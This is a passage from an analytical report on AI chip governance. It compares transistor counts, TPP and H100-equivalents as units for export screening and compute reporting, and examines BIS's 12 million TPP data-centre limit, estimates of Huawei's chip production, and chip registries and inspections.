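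The formula works reasonably well for the A100, which came out a year later. At 7 nm it gives 59 billion transistors, 10% above the real count. For the H100, the result depends on which node size is entered, and because the formula squares that number, it magnifies any exaggeration in it. NVIDIA's "4N" process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. Entering 5 nm gives 106 billion transistors and entering 4 nm gives 157 billion, but the real count is 80 billion.

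For older uses of chips, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that better transistors accounted for nearly all of the performance gains. Specialised Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per unit of area, with better transistors contributing a factor of 307 and design a factor of 1.7. Graphics chips drew video-game frames 13 to 16 times as fast, with design contributing a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Design contributed more, a factor of up to 6, when programmable chips ran image-recognition networks. Researchers were still finding better ways to run these networks, whereas Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation that leaves little to improve.

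Dally's account of NVIDIA's own progress seems to point the other way. It compares the company's inference chips from 2012 to 2024, a period in which the peak rate rose about 5,000-fold, and divides the gain into five factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 30% |
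| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Larger die area | 2 | 8% |

An earlier version, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), covered a 1,000-fold gain over ten years and attributed a factor of 2.5 to process technology. Dally still attributed little of the gain to process technology in June 2026, according to CEO Interviews' *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

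NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. The breakdown also mixes formats, comparing 32-bit operations in 2012 with sparse 4-bit ones in 2024. Dally counts the benefit of matrix units under "complex instructions", but these units are made of transistors, and NVIDIA could add so many only because newer processes and larger dies provided room.

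The B200 is 160 times as fast as the V100 by Dally's measure, but its TPP is only 18 times as high, because TPP removes most of the effect of shorter formats and all of the effect of sparsity. Its transistor count is 10 times as high, which equals about 80% of the growth in TPP on a logarithmic scale. Much of the increase in transistor count came from the B200's second die, so this comparison supports transistor count more than density as a predictor of performance.

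Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, reports that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware increased 36% a year. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman credits higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a much faster rate, 62% a year. They looked only at NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and included matrix units in the main trend, whereas Epoch AI covered about 170 devices from many makers and tracked matrix units separately.

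Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trend will continue, because number formats can't keep getting shorter. If they are right, transistor counts may become a better guide to AI performance. The 16-bit ratio has been nearly flat since 2022, which fits Fuchs and Wentzlaff's expectation that design gains would shrink as a field matured.

### A count as a ceiling

A high transistor count doesn't guarantee high AI performance, as the H20 shows. NVIDIA's Vera, a general-purpose processor, is an even clearer example. It has 227 billion transistors, according to Wccftech, which is more than the B200. NVIDIA sells one Vera and two Rubin GPUs as a unit, and the unit's advertised 4-bit speed is exactly twice that of a single Rubin, so Vera adds nothing to that figure.

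A low transistor count is more informative than a high one, because it limits how much arithmetic a chip can do. Multiplying the count by the highest known ratio of TPP to transistors gives a rough ceiling on the chip's TPP. The table applies this method to several NVIDIA designs, assuming that smaller versions would keep the same ratio.

| Design | TPP with 30 billion transistors | Billions of transistors needed for a TPP of 1,600 | Billions of transistors needed for a TPP of 4,800 |
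|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 2,800 | 17 | 52 |
| H100 (2022) | 5,900 | 8 | 24 |
| B300 (2025) | 8,100 | 6 | 18 |
| Rubin (2026) | 12,500 | 4 | 12 |

The maximum TPP for a chip with 30 billion transistors has more than quadrupled in six years. The foundry rule's area method leaves some margin. A die like the H100 that counts as 30 billion transistors under the rule would actually contain about 21 billion and have a TPP of about 4,200. That is still well above 1,600, where 3A090 begins for a chip with high performance density.

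The ceiling is most reliable within one period and one type of chip. At 16 bits, the H100, B200, B300 and Rubin all provide within about 7% of 185 TPP per billion transistors. An analyst could therefore estimate the 16-bit TPP of another flagship GPU from these years quite well from its transistor count alone. The same method would give an estimate more than six times too high for the H20.

Density matters more for cost and energy. At the H100's density, the A100's 54.2 billion transistors would fit on about 551 mm² instead of 826, and a wafer would hold about 100 dies instead of 62. The cost per chip would fall by less than these figures imply, because wafers from newer processes cost more. Smaller transistors and shorter wires also take less energy to switch, which lets more of a large chip run at once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that an 800 mm² chip made at 5 nm would lose about 70%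 of its potential speed if its power were limited to 800 watts.

An academic design gives a rough idea of how much density affects performance. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) estimates that a proposed chip on TSMC's 7 nm process would do 24% less 64-bit arithmetic per square millimetre than the B200. Adjusted to the same process, it would do 19% more. By these estimates, the B200's newer process increases its arithmetic per unit of area by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.5-fold difference in cell density between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes. The comparison somewhat favours the academic chip, because 64-bit arithmetic is a low priority for NVIDIA.

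### How much error a screening threshold can tolerate

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a harmless chip, so a foundry has to do some paperwork or BIS has to review a licence application. A miss lets a controlled chip through, and the foundry may then produce it in large numbers.

Suppose that foundries receive 2,000 designs a year from companies without approved status, and that 20 of these are controlled AI chips. If officials could review 375 cases a year, the number of extra applications BIS expected from the foundry rule, they could handle all 20 controlled chips and 355 false alarms. The threshold could therefore wrongly flag up to 18% of the other 1,980 designs before officials had more cases than they could review.

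Misses are much harder to accept. A miss rate of 5% would mean missing one controlled design a year. If that chip had a TPP of 4,800, 2,500 copies would reach a total TPP of 12 million, BIS's threshold for data centres. A transistor count used for screening should therefore be based on the most efficient designs available, even if it flags many chips like the H20 or Vera.

No practical transistor limit would catch every relevant chip. To catch every chip with Rubin's efficiency and a TPP of 1,600, the limit would have to be about 4 billion transistors, a third of the number in Apple's A14 phone processor from 2020. A limit of 12 billion would catch chips this efficient only if their TPP was about 5,000 or more, and it would already flag many current phone processors. The foundry can clear most of these phone processors in other ways, for example with a performance statement from an approved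 designer.

TPP per transistor has risen, so a transistor limit has to fall over time to restrict the same level of performance. BIS instead plans for the limit on packages without HBM to rise, reaching 40 billion transistors in 2029. Most AI chips of that size would perform worse without HBM. But Groq 3 relies on fast on-chip memory, and a version scaled down to 40 billion transistors would still have a TPP of about 3,900.

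## What unit should compute reporting use?

A foundry screens one chip design at a time. A data centre or a country holds many chips of different types, and a regulator who wants to know the total has to decide what to add up. It could count the hardware someone holds, which is a stock. It could count the operations that hardware can perform each second, which is a flow. Or it could count the operations someone spends on a task such as training a model, which is use. One equation connects the last two:

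operations used = peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve.

### Laws that count use

Laws on AI models mostly set thresholds based on the amount of compute used. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California and New York set their threshold for "frontier" models ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

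A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the model's stored values) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

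A regulator can't read this number off the hardware. The same cluster could spend three months training one large model, training twenty small ones, or answering users' questions. Regulators therefore rely on the developer to report how it used its chips, and outsiders can only check whether it had enough of them for the use it reports, or far more than it needed.

An early American reporting rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, asked companies to report both models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Unlike TPP, the cluster threshold did not adjust for the bit length of the numbers, so reaching it would have taken about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only half as many at 8 bits.

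### Aggregate TPP and the country allocations

Aggregate TPP is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's TPP, added over all types. A site with 500 H100s and 200 B200s has

500 × 15,832 + 200 × 36,000 = 15.1 million

The summed TPP of a stock of chips is a flow, because TPP is a peak rate. It can be calculated from an inventory and data sheets, without observing the chips running.

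The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have used TPP to cap the AI chips that most countries could receive, exempting a group of allies, as Export Compliance Daily reported at the time. Each capped country would have been allowed 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year would not have counted toward the cap. According to JD Supra, a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more under this small-order exception still required advance notice to BIS. Among the allies, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, the recipient had to certify that it would not pass the chips on or rent them outside the group, and above 253 million TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

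The table converts these figures into chips and adds the limit in the rule of November 2026.

| Provision | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Equivalent in Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a small-order shipment | 3,200,000 | 202 | 23 |
| Data-centre limit (November 2026) | 12,000,000 | 758 | 86 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 192 |
| Certificate to BIS before first export to an ally | 253,000,000 | 15,980 | 1,807 |
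| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,899 | 5,643 |

Press reports often described the allocation as 50,000 chips. Under a cap on chip count, however, a country that waited for Rubin could have acquired 7 billion TPP, almost nine times what the rule allowed. The rule's fixed TPP cap had the opposite drawback, because it would have shrunk each year relative to the size of ordinary data centres.

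The allocation also counted exports rather than the chips a country actually had. A chip that burned out in 2026 would still have used up part of the allowance, and a smuggled chip would never have been counted. Nobody learned how well the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have kept this count, because it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

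### The 12 million limit

The rule that rescinded the allocations applies the same unit to data centres. Before that rule, renting computing power was largely outside US export law. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

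A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already provided that much have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

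It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, with a combined TPP of 12,000,656 (758 × 15,832). It takes far fewer of the newer chips. NVIDIA sells Rubin GPUs in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of 10.1 million, so two racks in a data centre exceed the limit.

At 16 bits, chips totaling 12 million TPP can together perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If they run at 40% of their peak, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they complete 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. They would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶. Training at 8 bits would halve both times. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the limit. The limit is low if the aim is only to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips. It makes more sense for BIS's broader aim, which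 covers running advanced models as well as training them, and because training smaller models can matter too.

The limit is generous compared with the rule for shipping chips. A data centre abroad can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese customer without a licence, while a company needs a licence to ship even one to China.

Some chip sellers have ignored the number and told GPU rental companies that they won't supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. A seller that can't see who its customers rent to can enforce a complete ban more easily than a limit of 12 million.

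The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding sites together as points companies should consider commenting on. The calculation is open to dispute on at least three points.

One question is whose computing power to add up. One sentence in the rule's background section refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while another refers to volumes of compute for "companies". Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of four unrelated Chinese firms. Each firm has 7.9 million TPP, under the limit, but together they have 31.7 million.

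TPP also doesn't account for how long customers rent chips, because it is a rate. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for four hours exceeds the limit by a factor of 13, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite getting over 150 times as much computing. A limit on chip-hours or operations would rank the two correctly, but it would come too late for the decision BIS controls, which is whether to let the chips ship.

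The third point is which sites count as one.

### Linked data centres

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the limit didn't cover linked data centres, an operator could serve a customer from three buildings with 316 H100s each, and no building would exceed 5.1 million TPP.

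Operators do run separate buildings as one machine. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 km apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as a single cluster. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre. This is long compared with the delays inside one building, but designers can arrange the work so that chips at different sites exchange data less often. The developer is selling the system to companies that can't get enough power or land on one site, so more systems like it will probably follow.

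An ordinary cloud company is hard to classify because it copies data between its sites and moves work from busy sites to idle ones. On a broad reading, its worldwide network is one set of linked data centres, and 758 H100s rented to Chinese customers across thirty countries would be enough to require a licence. On a narrow reading, only sites that can train one model together would count as one set. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

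Biden's executive order had a more precise test, which counted machines in the same data centre connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. BIS could borrow the minimum link speed without requiring the machines to share a building. Engineers can measure link speed, so the rule would depend less on how lawyers interpret "as a unified whole".

Defining linked sites does not help when a customer combines chips rented from separate providers. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 119 million TPP, and each provider would know only about its own share. There is also a gap for chips that never leave the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

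### H100-equivalents

Researchers who track the world's computing power usually report it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of chip sales and large clusters, divides a chip's peak arithmetic rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. If the rate is TPP, this equals aggregate TPP divided by 15,832, the H100's TPP. The conversion adds no information, but "50,000 H100s" is easier to picture than 790 million TPP.

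The number of H100s a chip equals depends on what the analyst compares. The table converts one chip into H100s by three methods. The last uses memory bandwidth, which is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

| Chip | By 16-bit arithmetic | By highest TPP | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
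| NVIDIA B300 | 2.27 | 3.54 | 2.39 |

The choice of number format matters even more for Rubin than for the B300, since one Rubin chip equals 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 by its highest TPP, which is measured at 4 bits. Two analysts with identical sales figures could disagree by a factor of two about how much computing power NVIDIA sold in 2026. The 4-bit figure is misleading for a company that trains models at 16 bits, though it is fair for one that runs them at 4.

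Ignoring memory causes larger errors. A thousand H20s count as 150 H100s by TPP, but they may match more than a thousand H100s at generating a language model's answers, where memory bandwidth matters most. Groq 3 is an extreme case, since it counts as 0.6 H100s by TPP and about 45 by memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is no more realistic than the TPP figure, because each Groq chip has only half a gigabyte of this fast memory and a large model needs hundreds of chips.

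No single conversion factor can fix this, since a chip that is good at one task may be poor at another. A regulator can instead collect the number of chips of each model and publish the conversion separately. If developers move from 8-bit to 4-bit training, the regulator can then recalculate every old report, which it couldn't do if the reports gave only a total in H100-equivalents.

### A transistor census

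A regulator could also add up transistors. The attraction is that the count doesn't change with the number format and the manufacturer publishes it.

A thousand H100s contain 80 trillion transistors, and so do a thousand H20s, which use the same die with much of its arithmetic restricted. The H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, which exceeds the data-centre limit of 12 million, while the H20s have 2.4 million, a fifth of the limit. It would take 5,068 H20s, containing more than 400 trillion transistors, to exceed the limit.

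About 238 Rubin GPUs also hold 80 trillion transistors, but their combined TPP is 33 million, 14 times that of the H20s. About 6,800 Apple A14 phone processors would hold the same number, so a census that didn't first separate AI chips from everything else would mostly count transistors in phones and laptops. But once officials have sorted the chips by model, they know each chip's TPP and don't need to count transistors.

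### Estimating production from wafers

The physical measures are more useful where nobody will hand over an inventory. Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes. An outsider can estimate the number from what goes into the factory:

packages = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and packaging yield is the fraction of packages that still work after assembly. Die area affects the number of dies per wafer. Teardown reports suggest that the Ascend 910B die is about 665 mm², and by the approximation used earlier, about 80 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer.

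An estimate by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts partway through this chain, with the number of dies. In March 2025 Allen reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies that ended up with Huawei. Each Ascend 910C needs two, so that is enough for about a million packages. Industry sources told Allen that about 75% of them survived packaging, leaving about 750,000 working chips. At the TPP of about 12,000 estimated earlier for the 910C, those chips total about 9 billion TPP, or roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents.

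The number of dies per wafer provides a check on the first step. Two million dies would take 25,000 wafers if every die worked, and about 42,000 at a yield of 60%. That is a large order but well within TSMC's capacity.

Allen's figure describes the stock of dies Huawei had already obtained, not its annual production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who then headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Huawei can't turn every die into a finished chip at once. Each package also needs HBM, and SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that HBM limited Huawei's output more than logic dies did. A wafer-based estimate is therefore an upper bound on finished chips.

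For dies made in China, the yield is the least reliable figure. If SMIC devoted 5,000 wafers a month to the same die, Huawei would get 720,000 packages a year at a 40% yield and 360,000 at a 20% yield, using Allen's packaging figure. SMIC publishes neither its yield nor how it divides its wafers between phone chips and AI chips, and an error in either estimate causes a proportional error in the total.

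Transistor density helps to predict what happens when the factory improves. If Huawei moved the design unchanged from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3, the rise from 93 to 113.4 MTr/mm² would shrink the die from 665 to about 545 mm², and a wafer would hold 101 dies instead of 80. Smaller dies also catch fewer defects. In the simplest model, the fraction of dies that work is

yield = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. A yield of 40% at 665 mm² would become 47% at 545 mm². Working dies per wafer would rise from 32 to about 48, half as many again. This is a best case, because memory and analogue circuits shrink less than logic cells, and a new process usually starts with more defects than the old one.

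### Trade figures and electricity

A country's total depends on imports and exports as well as production. Nanos and colleagues have long found more GPUs leaving the factories than data centres outside China report installing. They also found that China's customs records show 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan's records show leaving for China. Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is counted only in China's figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many are AI servers. That is good evidence of what passed through, but it doesn't show the number or types of chips.

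The restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China have been estimated at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Analysts often use power as a unit for national totals because it limits what a data centre can run and leaves traces such as substations and cooling equipment. But the same amount of power can support very different amounts of computing, depending on the chip. If a facility needs twice the rated power of its chips, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s with a combined TPP of 17 billion, 1.9 million H20s with 4.4 billion, or 750,000 B200s with 27 billion.

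Even the power figures are uncertain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. These totals aren't limited to AI chips.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would replace much of this guesswork with a list of each package's serial number, model, owner and location. Owners would report any sale or move. In *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), Grunewald and Aird of IAPS proposed combining a registry with inspections of randomly chosen chips. An inspector would ask to see the chips with particular serial numbers, and an owner who had sold them couldn't produce them.

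A random check can detect missing chips with a small sample. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample size needed barely changes with the size of the site, so 59 is enough for 10,000 chips or 100,000. BIS already accepts sampling in the laboratory tests that its January 2026 policy requires, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory chooses the sample.

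International proposals go further, because governments that distrust each other would want to check how chips are used as well as how many each country has. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Inspectors would later compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's records of its training runs. The scheme fails if a country has chips that inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain.

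A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would require countries to register and monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers and total about 253,000 TPP, one forty-seventh of BIS's limit. With a threshold this low, whether many small installations are covered depends on the conversion factor. Sixteen H20s would count as 2.4 H100s by arithmetic performance and 19 by memory bandwidth.

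An inspector standing in a data centre could confirm some of these quantities and not others:

- The number of packages is easy to check, if tedious, because the chips sit under heat sinks in closed servers. Serial numbers can be forged, so a cryptographic identity inside the chip would be better evidence.
- An X-ray can show how many dies and HBM stacks a package contains. To measure the area of a die or the pitch of its gates, a laboratory generally has to open the package, and usually destroys it.
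- To tell an H100 from an H20, the inspector has to run a test program. A timed matrix multiplication gives a lower bound on the chip's arithmetic rate, since the owner could have slowed the chip down for the visit.
- A meter on the power supply limits how many chips can be running at full speed. It says nothing about what they are computing.
- Fibre between two sites is visible, and so is the equipment at each end. Whether the operator uses it to run the sites as one cluster is a question of software.

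None of these checks would find a building that its owner never declared. To find one, inspectors would have to compare the registry with estimates of chip production, which are too rough to reveal anything small. A thousand Ascend 910Cs, enough to reach 12 million TPP, are only 0.13% of Allen's 750,000 chips. Doubling or halving the assumed yield would change an estimate of SMIC's output by hundreds of thousands of chips.
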